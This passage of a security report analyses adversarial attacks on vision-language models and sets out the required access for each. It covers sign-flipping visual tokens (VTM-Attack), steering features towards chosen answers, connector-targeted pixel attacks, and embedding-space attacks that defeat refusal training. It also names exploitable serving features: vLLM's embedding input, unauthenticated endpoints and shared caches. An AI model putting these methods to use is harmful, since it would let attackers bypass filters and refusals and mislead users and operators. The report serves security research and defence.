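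An attacker can reverse the signs of tokens on the link without any weights, but must know where in the message the array begins and how it stores numbers. If there is no cap on the number of altered tokens, it is simpler for an attacker who has the encoder and connector, which anyone can download for an open model, to compute the visual tokens of a different picture of the same size and substitute the whole array.

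Speed is only a minor obstacle for an attacker. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the computation for choosing tokens took 36 milliseconds with the optimised method and 0.06 milliseconds at random. The optimised method also needs the complete array, so the attacker has to hold the request until the last token arrives and then forward it, which could add seconds if the onward connection is slow. An attacker who picks tokens at random can alter them as they arrive.

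Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave encryption out of their threat model, although it largely decides whether the attack is possible. In a comparable text-only system, *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the device and the server exchange encrypted arrays. But encryption that only hides the content would not stop sign reversal. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message with a secret bit, so if an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in the decrypted one. A 16-bit number in the usual format keeps its sign in the first bit:

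$$1.5 = 0\;01111\;1000000000, \qquad -1.5 = 1\;01111\;1000000000.$$

An attacker who knows the layout of the message can flip that bit in every number of a token without reading any of them. Authenticated encryption prevents this because the server detects and rejects any altered message. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind secure websites, allows only authenticated encryption, so an app that uses it correctly prevents attackers from altering the numbers in transit. An attacker would need to exploit a mistake, such as an app that accepts any certificate, or control a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

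An attacker on an unprotected link also has easier targets than the visual tokens. Zhang, Hu and colleagues rule out changes to the prompt because text manipulation is easier to detect. But if the reply returns over the same link, the attacker can replace it with the exact wording they want, which sign reversal does not allow.

TLS does not protect a cloud-edge system from the device's owner, who can modify or replace the app and send the server any array of the right shape over a secure connection. An ordinary customer can therefore write visual tokens. The split also puts the encoder and connector of an otherwise closed model on every customer's device. Anyone who extracts the weights can use them for connector-targeted image attacks.

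### Serving software that accepts ready-made embeddings

Operators run language models with serving software such as the open-source program vLLM. According to its documentation page *Multimodal Inputs*, a client can submit precomputed image embeddings instead of an image. The client sends the array as encoded text in a field called `image_embeds`, and vLLM passes it directly to the language model. For Qwen3-VL, the array must also include the DeepStack features, so the client controls everything the language model receives about the image.

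As of June 2026, vLLM accepts embeddings only if the operator starts the server with the option `--enable-mm-embeds`. The documentation tells operators to enable this option only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine. It does not mention the risk of correctly shaped embeddings that make the model misbehave.

The crash risk comes from a known flaw in vLLM from version 0.5.5 up to, but not including, 0.11.1. OSV's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that a user could crash the engine with an array that had the right number of dimensions but the wrong size. vLLM checked only the number of dimensions (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2019*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5 takes 576 × 4,096 numbers, so an array of 576 × 4,095 would have passed the check and failed later. The flaw's severity score is 8.3 out of 10, with a high impact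 on availability and none on integrity. The fix prevents these crashes but doesn't block an adversarial array of the right size, which is valid input.

A user who submits adversarial embeddings is attacking their own conversation, so the likely victim is the operator. The user might want the model to answer a request that it normally refuses. The attack would bypass a filter that inspects uploaded images, because the user submits embeddings instead of an image. The user doesn't need any weights to send an embedding array, but normally needs the language model's weights to find one that produces a particular reply. Operators often use vLLM to serve models whose weights are public, so the user may have access to them.

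Authenticated encryption does not help here because the attacker is the legitimate sender. Access control matters more. *PYSEC-2026-2019* recommends keeping out untrusted users with an API key, a secret that clients must send with each request, but vLLM's *Security* warns operators not to rely on the key alone. The server requires the key for addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`, but `/invocations` reaches the same inference functions without it. If embedding input is switched on, anyone who can reach `/invocations` could presumably submit embeddings. vLLM recommends putting a proxy in front of the server that allows only requests to approved addresses.

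vLLM's cache might allow an attack on other users. The server normally identifies each image by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, and reuses earlier work when the same image returns. Clients may instead supply their own identifier, and *Multimodal Inputs* shows an example that uses the image's web address. Suppose several users share one cache. An attacker could submit false embeddings under the address of a popular picture, and another client that sends the same identifier might then get the attacker's version. This is a deduction from the documented behaviour, not a demonstrated attack, and an ordinary wrong image under that identifier would serve nearly as well.

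Other serving software has similar inputs. NVIDIA's Dynamo coordinates groups of model servers, and NVIDIA lists support for precomputed embeddings with one of its three backends, TensorRT-LLM. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, operators using Dynamo's vLLM backend must explicitly enable any multimodal input, including embeddings, so that a server does not accidentally process data from untrusted sources.

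### Encoders on separate machines

A large service may run the encoder and the language model on different machines, so that it can add encoders when users send many images. LMSYS's *EPD Disaggregation* (2026) describes this setup in SGLang, another serving program. The encoder servers hold no language-model weights. They send embeddings to servers that hold only the language model, and those servers combine the embeddings with the text tokens.

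vLLM's *Disaggregated Encoder* describes the same arrangement. The embeddings can travel over an ordinary TCP connection or by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which one machine reads another's memory without involving its processor. vLLM calls the software that moves them a "connector", but it has nothing to do with the network between encoder and language model. In a guide for its own AI chips, AWS has the language-model engine pull each embedding straight from the encoder's device memory.

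Unlike the cloud-edge prototypes, these are documented features of software that companies can deploy today. The visual tokens normally stay inside the data centre, so an outside attacker must first get onto the internal network. From there, the attacker can corrupt tokens without the model's weights and may face few defences. vLLM's *Security* describes all communication between its nodes as insecure by default and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. Some of that traffic uses PyTorch's distributed functions, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere.

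Turning on TLS for requests may not protect the visual embeddings. According to NVIDIA's *TCP TLS*, requests and replies between Dynamo's front end and its workers travel as plain text unless the operator enables TLS. But the encoding worker passes embeddings to the language-model worker through a separate transfer system called NIXL, as NVIDIA's *Encoder Disaggregation* explains.

Authenticated encryption between the machines would stop an attacker on the network, but not one who can write to stored embeddings. vLLM can keep these embeddings in a shared remote cache. vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* describes how the encoder side sends them to remote storage and the language-model side loads them before it starts processing a request. An attacker with write access could replace the embeddings stored for a form or logo that many people upload. Later requests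 with the same image could then receive the false embeddings until the cache entry was removed, even if the attacker no longer had access.

The isolation that these systems depend on can fail. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published details of a vulnerability in SGLang's separated-encoder system, CVE-2026-3060. The software read incoming messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, and did not check who had sent them. Anyone who knew the port and could reach it could run code on the server. An attacker who can run code on the language-model server has little reason to limit the attack to visual tokens. CERT/CC later added that the message broker had accepted connections on all network interfaces without users knowing. SGLang's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.10.

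### A compromised host or a malicious operator

The server's operator, or an intruder with the same rights, can change the image, the prompt, the visual tokens, the weights and the reply. This attacker does not need to obtain the weights separately because they are already on the server. Authenticated encryption on the network does not stop this attacker, because the server decrypts each request before processing it.

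vLLM's *Security* lists several ways to take over parts of a server. The address `/update_weights`, which can alter the model's behaviour, requires no API key, so an attacker may need only to reach the server's port. A plugin can silently replace one of the standard functions, although vLLM loads such plugins only if the operator names them. vLLM also loads files from its cache directories without verifying their integrity, and some of these files can run code.

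With so many options, this attacker would have few reasons to perturb features directly. Doing so leaves the image, the prompt and the weights intact, but so does output tampering, which also gives exact control over the wording. The main advantage of altering visual tokens is that the model then generates the false answer itself. If the attacker swaps in the tokens of a picture with a blue coat, the model's description and any explanation will probably agree with each other, whereas a single word replaced in the output may contradict the rest of the reply.

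### Access needed for each attack

Image attacks need much less access to the system. The attacker does not have to be the user, as long as the model processes the attacker's image, for example on a web page that an assistant reads. Encrypting the connection does not prevent the attack because the image is already adversarial before it is sent.

To poison the connector, an attacker must get altered weights into the system, for instance by publishing a connector that a developer installs. Cloud-edge systems may give attackers another way to do this. *From Models to Systems* describes a framework by Gan and colleagues in which the cloud trains on difficult examples and sends a small update back to the device. If such updates include the connector, whoever controls them can change its weights.

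| Attack | What the attacker must control | Weights needed | Does authenticated encryption stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feature perturbation on the device-to-cloud link | The link | None to corrupt tokens | Yes |
| Direct feature perturbation by a client | Their own device, or access to an embedding input | None to send tokens; usually the language model's for a chosen reply | No |
| Direct feature perturbation between data-centre machines | The internal network or a shared cache | None to corrupt tokens | Yes on the network, no in the cache |
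| Direct feature perturbation on the server | The host | None beyond those on the host | No |
| Encoder-targeted image attack | An image that the model will process | The encoder's, or a surrogate's | No |
| Connector-targeted image attack | An image that the model will process | The encoder's and the connector's, or a surrogate's | No |
| End-to-end image attack | An image that the model will process | The whole model's or a surrogate's; none with enough queries | No |
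| Connector poisoning | The connector's weights before deployment, and later an input that triggers the behaviour | The connector's; the training method determines what else | No |
| Output tampering | The serving software, or the link that carries the reply | None | Only on the link |

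## What happens when an attacker changes the features directly?

An attacker who can write visual tokens may want to spoil the reply or to make the model give one particular answer. Spoiling the reply can require no knowledge of the model, as in the Vision Token Manipulation Attack (VTM-Attack), a device-to-cloud attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. The attack usually alters 10% of the visual tokens. The researchers tested it on three Qwen2.5-VL models (3, 7 and 72 billion parameters) and three InternVL3.5 models (4, 8 and 38 billion).

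Each model was evaluated on four benchmarks. OCRBench tests reading text in pictures, MMBench asks multiple-choice questions about images, HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions designed to elicit answers based on expectation instead of the picture, and MathVista contains math problems with diagrams. The attack ruined some models' scores and barely affected others'.

### Four ways to alter a token

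VTM-Attack applies one of four changes to a random tenth of the visual tokens. Here $v_i$ is an original token and $\hat v_i$ is what the server receives.

- Permutation moves the chosen tokens into one another's positions, $\hat v_{\sigma(i)} = v_i$ with $\sigma(i) \neq i$, so that none of them stays where it was.
- Masking replaces each with zeros, $\hat v_i = 0$.
- Gaussian perturbation adds random noise, $\hat v_i = v_i + \lVert v_i\rVert_2\,\epsilon_i$, where each entry of $\epsilon_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
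- Sign flip reverses each token, $\hat v_i = -v_i$.

Masking moves a token by its own length and a sign flip moves it by twice its length, but the noise is about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the token. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each token has 2,048 numbers, so the noise is about 45 times as long as the token, and the altered token points in an almost random direction. According to *LatentLens* (2026), visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens even before any noise is added. Dividing the noise by $\sqrt d$ would have moved each token by roughly its own length. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the Gaussian results show the effect of replacing a tenth of the tokens with noise rather than slightly disturbing them.

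### Results with a tenth of the tokens altered

The table gives accuracy on MMBench in per cent. In the last column, an optimisation chose which tokens to flip.

| Model | No attack | Permutation | Masking | Gaussian | Sign flip | Sign flip, optimised choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 | 76.39 | 74.14 | 49.77 | 2.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 | 79.56 | 24.69 | 62.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
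| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 | 87.77 | 88.31 | 32.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 | 79.56 | 80.03 | 78.25 | 27.24 | 25.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 | 81.03 | 81.42 | 80.11 | 79.72 | 80.01 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 | 85.75 | 86.53 | 86.15 | 86.46 | 86.22 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack can reduce accuracy "by up to 88.31%". The unit is percentage points, since accuracy in the third row falls from 88.39% to 0.08%, a relative loss of 99.9%. This is the worst case among six very different models. In the same table, random sign flips reduce InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy by half a point.

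Sign flips did the most damage of the four manipulations in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The language model's attention layers may explain this. They score each token with a dot product, as the Q-Former does, and a token's weight grows exponentially with its score. In a layer that adds no constants, flipping a token's sign also flips the sign of its score. A token that would have scored −2 and received little weight now scores 2, so its weight relative to the unaltered tokens grows by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. Its content also enters the weighted average with the opposite sign.

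That account doesn't explain why the two larger InternVL models are so robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues credit the family's architecture and the way it combines images with text, but they ran no experiment to separate these factors. InternVL3.5-4B lost 54 points on MMBench and 63 on OCRBench, so belonging to the family doesn't by itself make a model robust.

The MathVista results deserve less weight than the others. Without any attack, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the 72-billion-parameter one, 56.40% to 47.30%. Permuting a tenth of the tokens lowered the larger model's score by 19.4 points on MathVista but by less than one point on each of the other benchmarks. Both oddities suggest a problem with the test set-up or the scoring.

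### Larger shares of tokens

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also raised the share of altered tokens in steps from 10% to 100%. On OCRBench, accuracy changed as follows.

| Model | No attack | 10% flipped | 50% flipped | 100% flipped | 100% permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9 | 35.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
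| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 18.0 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 22.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7 | 68.6 | 31.3 | 0.8 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6 | 82.3 | 58.3 | 0.6 | 26.4 |

The larger InternVL models fail gradually, and an attacker has to flip most of their tokens to make them useless. But the ranking reverses when the attacker shuffles all the tokens (last column). The Qwen models still read most of the text, while the InternVL models lose about 60 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that permutation stays relatively mild even when it affects more tokens, but this is true only of the Qwen models.

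Order matters less for questions that don't involve reading. The InternVL models still scored 70% to 76% on MMBench with every token shuffled. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens after the connector and found only minor drops on four sets of questions about images. It describes the model as treating an image almost as a "bag of tokens".

A model's answers can change even when its overall accuracy barely does. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the encoder's features just before the connector in TinyLLaVA, a model with a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. On 192 questions about whether an object was in the picture, accuracy fell by an average of 0.17 points over three shuffles, but 4.69% of the answers changed. In a pilot with 64 questions, the score didn't change because two right answers became wrong and two wrong ones became right.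 An untargeted attacker would count all four changes as successes.

### Choosing which tokens to flip

A random tenth of the tokens may include many that hardly matter. The refined version of VTM-Attack therefore gives each token a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and reverses the token partially, $\tilde v_i = (1-2w_i)\,v_i$. A weight of 0 leaves the token alone, 0.5 turns it into zeros and 1 flips it. The attacker looks for the weights that maximise

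$$\mathcal L(w) = \lVert \mathrm{Attn}(\tilde V)-\mathrm{Attn}(V)\rVert_F^2 \;-\; \lambda\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the simplified self-attention from earlier. The squared difference measures how much the flips disturb it. That measure favours long tokens, yet normalisation layers in the real model cancel much of the effect of length, so the term with $\lambda$ penalises choosing them.

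Two single-number tokens, 2 and 1, show the effect. For the value 2, the simplified attention gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and an output of 1.88. For the value 1, the output is 1.73. Flipping the sign of the longer token, 2, changes the outputs to −1.99 and 0.86, a total squared difference of 15.8. Flipping the shorter one changes them to 1.99 and −0.86, a total squared difference of 6.7. Without a penalty, the attacker would flip the longer token. That token has 80% of the total squared length, so with $\lambda = 20$ its score drops to $15.8 - 16 = -0.2$. The shorter token's score is $6.7 - 4 = 2.7$, so the attacker flips that one instead.

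In the real attack, every weight starts at 0.1, and the attacker takes 30 gradient steps. After each step, the attacker clips the weights to the range from 0 to 1 and rescales them so that their sum moves towards the number of tokens that may be altered. The attacker also sets $\lambda$ separately for each image, so that the penalty's gradient starts at half the average size of the disturbance's gradient. Finally, the attacker flips the tokens with the largest weights.

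The attack gains little from these 36 milliseconds of extra computation. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the optimised choice did more damage than a random one in 16, the same in 4 and less in 4, with a median gain of 0.6 percentage points. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on OCRBench, where accuracy was 35.7% with random flips, 34.6% with flips chosen using the disturbance measure alone, and 30.5% with the penalty added.

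The optimised choice lowered InternVL3.5-38B's HallusionBench score from 73.40% to 52.31%, a drop of 21 points, but lowered no other score by more than 6 points. The 52.31% figure may be a mistake, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 951, as nearly all the other HallusionBench scores do. With 497 right answers the score would be 52.26%, and with 498 it would be 52.37%.

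### Broken replies or mistaken perception?

The scores suggest that the Qwen models collapsed because they stopped producing usable answers at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to a loss of visual understanding, in which the altered tokens disrupt how the model perceives objects, their attributes and their positions.

HallusionBench provides the clearest evidence because guessing gets about half of its yes-or-no questions right. After random sign flips, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.11%, or 1 question out of 951, and the two smaller Qwen models scored zero. A model that misjudged the picture but still answered yes or no would be right some of the time. When the attacker instead set every visual token to zero, the 72-billion-parameter model received nothing from the image but still scored 46.37%.

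Flipped tokens must do harm beyond removing information. On MMBench, the same model scored 80.65% with 80% of its tokens set to zero, so the remaining fifth contained enough information to answer most questions. With only 10% flipped, it scored 0.23%. Zeros also harm Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose MMBench score fell from 79.87% to 24.69% when a tenth of its tokens were masked.

On MMBench itself, a score near zero may not be below chance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the scoring software described in *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which offers a much stricter scoring method called CircularEval, introduced in *MMBench* (2023). CircularEval asks a four-option question four times, with the options rotated, and counts it as correct only if the model gets all four right. Random guessing scores 25% on ordinary four-option questions but only $(1/4)^4$, or 0.4%, under CircularEval, and a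 model that always picks "A" scores zero. Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't state whether they used CircularEval, so the HallusionBench results are the better guide.

Qiao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They compared only the model's scores for "yes" and "no", so the model could not give an unusable reply. When they replaced all the encoder features with random vectors of the same mean and spread, accuracy fell from 79.17% to 54.17%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the random vectors also kept the main correlations between features, accuracy was 51.04%. These tests used a smaller model and altered the features before the connector, so they support this explanation but don't prove it for Qwen2.5-VL.

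InternVL3.5-38B failed differently, scoring 46.79% on HallusionBench with every token reversed. It must still have given yes-or-no answers to many of the questions, and its errors look like those of a model without a picture. Such errors could mislead a user, whereas an unusable reply mostly denies the user an answer, which an attacker on the link could also do by blocking the connection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues print no sample replies, so readers can't check what the models wrote under attack.

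### Steering features towards a chosen answer

To make a model identify a yellow taxi as pink, an attacker has to find a change to the visual tokens that raises the score of "pink" without affecting the rest of the scene. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this, developed to study how models represent images. The method requires the language model's weights.

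The researcher first asks the model a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" The language model turns the visual tokens and the question into a final vector $h$. Each word $t$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $w_t$, and the word's score is $w_t\cdot h$. Let $\hat v$ be the average of the visual tokens that cover the object. For small changes, $h$ responds almost linearly:

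$$h' \approx h + J\,(\hat v' - \hat v),$$

where $J$ is a matrix of partial derivatives. The method averages $J$ over a few images, so the result doesn't depend much on any one of them. It then computes the direction that favours the target word over the source word and adds it to every token $v_i$ of the object:

$$\delta = J^\top(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{source}}), \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i + \alpha\,\lVert\hat v\rVert\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

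The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. As long as the linear approximation holds, this edit raises the target's score relative to the source's by $\alpha\lVert\hat v\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$, the largest increase possible for an edit of that length.

For example, suppose each token has two numbers, the object's average token has length 10, and "yellow" scores 3 above "pink". If $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$, its length is 0.5, so at $\alpha = 1$ the attacker adds $10 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)$ to each of the object's tokens. This raises the score of "pink" relative to "yellow" by $0.3 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 8 = 5$. "Pink" now scores 2 above "yellow", which makes it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable.

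Finding $\delta$ by chance would be harder than the example suggests. Each of Qwen3-VL-4B's tokens has 2,560 numbers, so a shift of the same length in a random direction would change the gap by only about 0.08 on average, and would be as likely to favour "yellow" as "pink". Random changes can ruin a reply because many directions do damage, but very few of them lead to a particular answer.

de Senneville and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL-4B with photographs from a large set of labelled objects. They counted a success only if the target was the model's single most probable next word out of the entire vocabulary. The success rates below are in per cent, at $\alpha = 1$.

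| Method | Images per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear classifier | 256 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 1 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 27.5 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 16 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 43.8 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, target absent from those images | 16 | 25.2 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 |

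In the first three rows, the target was always one of the four most common concepts of its type, such as the four most common colours, and the method had used images of all four to estimate $J$. The attack succeeded far less often with rarer targets, shown in the last row. It was harder to change an object's identity than its appearance, because identity takes up a large part of each token.

The edit changes the visual tokens, not the response to one prompt, so it also works with other questions. The researchers tested it with questions worded differently from the one used to estimate $J$. When they estimated $J$ with an English question and then asked in Chinese, colour changes still succeeded 83.0% of the time, but changes to the object's name succeeded only 11.7% of the time.

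Side effects were small. When the attack was strong enough to change a colour, material, shape or activity in 40% of attempts, it also flipped 4.3% of the answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions and changed the object's name 8.7% of the time. At the same success rate, the trained classifier flipped 5.9% of the answers and changed the name 10.9% of the time.

The steered replies read normally, and the model may invent details to support the false attribute. In one example, the researchers added "damaged" to the tokens of a parked aeroplane and asked whether it could take off. The model said it could not, citing a broken propeller, missing wings and a shattered fuselage. For each example, the researchers chose the image region by hand and used the smallest strength that changed the answer, so the examples show what is possible but not how often it happens. Adding four attributes at once was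 less reliable, and the outcome depended on the wording of the question.

Steering doesn't require a bigger change to each token than breaking does, but it alters more tokens. At $\alpha = 1$, each token moves by the length of the object's average token, which is at most half as far, on average, as a sign flip would move it. The researchers cropped each photograph closely around the object, so the edited region covers about half of the image or more, compared with VTM-Attack's usual 10%.

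InternVL3.5-8B appears in both studies. Reversing a random tenth of its tokens lowered its MMBench score by 3.5 points, and with half reversed, it still answered 63.62% of the questions correctly. Decoder-as-a-Probe changed the colour the model reported in 72.5% of attempts and the activity in 68.8%. A model that tolerates random corruption can therefore still be easy for an attacker with its weights to steer.

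Qwen3-VL's extra DeepStack routes could in principle have carried information that conflicted with the edited tokens. The steering formula changes only one array, so if the experiments left the other routes untouched, those routes did little to protect the model.

On an older graphics card, estimating a direction takes 0.37 seconds per image for a yes-or-no question and 185 seconds for an open one. The direction then works on new images, and applying it takes little computation. An attacker on the link between a device and the cloud could add the same vector to every request, but would need to have the weights of the model or a close copy and to know which tokens cover the object.

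The method fails for some concepts. It uses only the first token of an answer to an open question, so it cannot distinguish "riding horse" from "riding bike". It also never succeeded in turning an object "maroon", a word that the model's vocabulary splits into several tokens.

### From steered features to pixels

An attacker who can change only the image can still move the visual tokens along the same direction, $\delta$. De Senneville and colleagues did this by optimising the pixels. They count the connector as part of the vision encoder, so in this report's terms theirs is a connector-targeted image attack. The attacker needs the language model once, to find $\delta$, but not to optimise the pixels. In the researchers' measurements, this approach was 2.5 times faster than an attack that backpropagates through the language model.

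Most feature changes in a model like LLaVA-1.5 correspond to no image, but this attack doesn't need an image that reproduces the edited tokens exactly. The image only has to shift the tokens far enough along one direction, without changing the thousands of other dimensions in ways that affect the answer.

The researchers demonstrate the attack on two pictures. They altered a photograph of a dress to make Ministral 3 3B see the dress as damaged, and they describe the change as invisible to the eye. When they asked whether the clothing was in good condition, the model's answer changed from yes to no. When they asked whether the dress was a good buy at $30, the model mentioned visible wear and tear. They also altered a photograph of poisonous fly agaric mushrooms with a budget of 8/255, which left visible noise in the blurry parts. Ministral 3 14B then described the mushrooms as edible morels.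 Two examples are not enough to estimate a success rate, and the researchers did not release the code for these attacks.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* needs a word for what the attacker wants the model to see. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses a second picture instead, in an attack called TokRA, and looks for pixel changes of at most 4/255 that make the source image's visual tokens resemble the target's. Its loss compares the tokens position by position:

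$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(f_s^{(i)}(x),\,f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\right).$$

Here $f_s^{(i)}$ is token $i$ in stream $s$, and $S$ contains the four streams that carry image features to the language model. The loss would be −1 if every token in every stream pointed in the same direction as its counterpart, because each cosine would then be 1. TokRA covers all four streams so that none of them still encodes the original picture. The optimisation does not use the language model, but the attacker has to supply a picture of what the model should see, resized to match the source.

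### Full access to an open language model

Steering a colour does not control the wording of the reply. An attacker who has all of a language model's weights can go further with an embedding-space attack, which optimises the input vectors directly. In the text-only version, the attacker adds a few free vectors to a request that the model would normally refuse. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the opening of a compliant answer, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors until that opening becomes likely.

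Changing the embeddings directly gives an attacker much finer control than typing text. At each position in Qwen3-VL-4B's input, someone who types a prompt can choose among 151,936 vocabulary entries, while someone with direct access to the embeddings can freely adjust 2,560 numbers. Embedding attacks on open models show that refusal training gives little protection against someone who controls the model's input vectors and can compute gradients.

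Visual tokens enter the language model in the same sequence as text embeddings, so changing them gives an attacker the same freedom as changing text embeddings. An attacker who controls all of the connector's output can submit the tokens that an adversarial image would produce, and can therefore do at least as well as the end-to-end image attack by Wang, Wang and colleagues, which succeeded about 90% of the time.

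People who run an open model on their own computer gain little from embedding-space attacks, because they could also retrain the model to stop refusing. These attacks matter more against someone else's server that runs a model with public weights and accepts precomputed embeddings.

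## Which connector designs are easier to attack through the image?

An attacker who cannot write visual tokens directly has to change the image, and the connector determines how those changes reach the language model. Zhang and colleagues compared the Q-Former with the MLP and found that, on one family of Q-Former models, a loss on the connector's output guides the attack better than a loss on the encoder's output. They concluded that Q-Formers make a model easier to attack and that MLPs add no weakness beyond the encoder's own, which is a broader claim than their measurements support. Other researchers have since broken MLP models badly by attacking only the encoder.

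### Comparing two losses

The test compares an image attack on the encoder with one on the connector. The connector loss is the mean squared difference between the clean and altered visual tokens, and the encoder loss applies the same formula to the encoder's output, $F$. Each attack uses PGD to maximise its loss within a perturbation budget of 8/255. If the connector attack lowers the model's accuracy more than the encoder attack does, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the connector adds a vulnerability.

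For a given question, the encoder's output fully determines the connector's output. Both attacks also choose from the same set of altered images, so both can reach the same results. The test therefore measures which distance better guides an attack toward damaging changes. The connector loss has an advantage if some large changes in the encoder's output do little damage, because the encoder attack may waste its budget on them.

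The targets were four InstructBLIP models and eight LLaVA variants (apparently six models plus two versions with fewer visual tokens). The InstructBLIP models share an encoder and a Q-Former design but have different language models. All the models answered 2,000 questions about photographs from VQA v2, where an answer's score depends on how well it agrees with people's answers. These are the white-box scores under PGD.

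| Model | Connector | Clean images | Encoder attack | Connector attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP | 77.31 | 69.30 | 71.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MLP | 78.56 | 70.55 | 72.91 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | Q-Former | 72.43 | 43.51 | 34.15 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | Q-Former | 71.86 | 43.57 | 31.01 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | Q-Former | 75.53 | 44.94 | 41.48 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | Q-Former | 68.22 | 42.02 | 36.96 |

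Targeting the connector did more damage than targeting the encoder on all four Q-Former models and less on both MLP models. These differences are larger than the spread over five repetitions, which was at most 0.25.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the language model. The connector loss lowered the scores of the two FlanT5 versions by another 9 and 13 points, but those of the Vicuna versions by only 3 and 5. The gap was wider with a Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the total size of the change to the image instead of capping the change to each pixel. Targeting the connector with this attack lowered the FlanT5 scores from about 41 to 15.85 and 11.52, while the Vicuna versions lost another 3 and 6 points. A model that gave plausible answers without seeing the picture would probably score well above 11.52, so the FlanT5 models may have stopped giving usable answers.

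### Attacks with a substitute connector

In the grey-box tests, Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of surrogate connector described earlier. They attacked each InstructBLIP model through Q-Formers borrowed from the two Vicuna versions, and four LLaVA-1.6 models through MLPs borrowed from LLaVA-1.5. They also trained Q-Formers from scratch on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using a different language model from the target's, and trained MLPs from scratch with LLaVA's official recipe.

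The next table shows how many more points, on average, the target lost when the attacker aimed at the connector instead of the encoder. A negative number means the connector attack was weaker. The borrowed Q-Former row leaves out cases where the connector was the target's own.

| Connector used for the attack | Q-Former, PGD | Q-Former, Carlini–Wagner | MLP, PGD | MLP, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
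| The target's own | 7.6 | 16.1 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Borrowed from a sibling | 4.4 | 4.3 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Trained from scratch | 3.1 | 1.2 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The advantage appears in every row but shrinks as the attacker knows less. With a surrogate trained from scratch, it is small compared with the 28.5 points that InstructBLIP loses on average to the PGD encoder attack alone. Using three such surrogates at once raises the PGD advantage to 5.3 points. A surrogate trained only to write captions works almost as well as one trained on all three of BLIP-2's first-stage objectives, which makes the attack easier to prepare.

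Scores on InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B suggest that these attacks are not optimal. Images made using the 13B version's Q-Former lowered the model's score to 39.76, while images made using its own Q-Former lowered it only to 41.48. An attacker with the exact weights should do at least as well as one with an approximation, so the white-box attack had not found the most harmful images.

Zhang and colleagues also report large losses on other tasks. With a Q-Former trained from scratch, the attack cut the accuracy of the Vicuna-7B version on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 81.0% to 14.9%. They give no encoder-only score for that task, so the drop is not evidence that the connector contributed.

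### Architecture or number of tokens?

InstructBLIP's Q-Former passes on 32 tokens and LLaVA-1.5's MLP passes on 576, so the difference might come from the number of tokens alone. To check this, Zhang and colleagues averaged LLaVA's visual tokens in square blocks. Blocks of 2 × 2 leave 144 tokens, and blocks of 4 × 4 leave 36, close to the Q-Former's 32.

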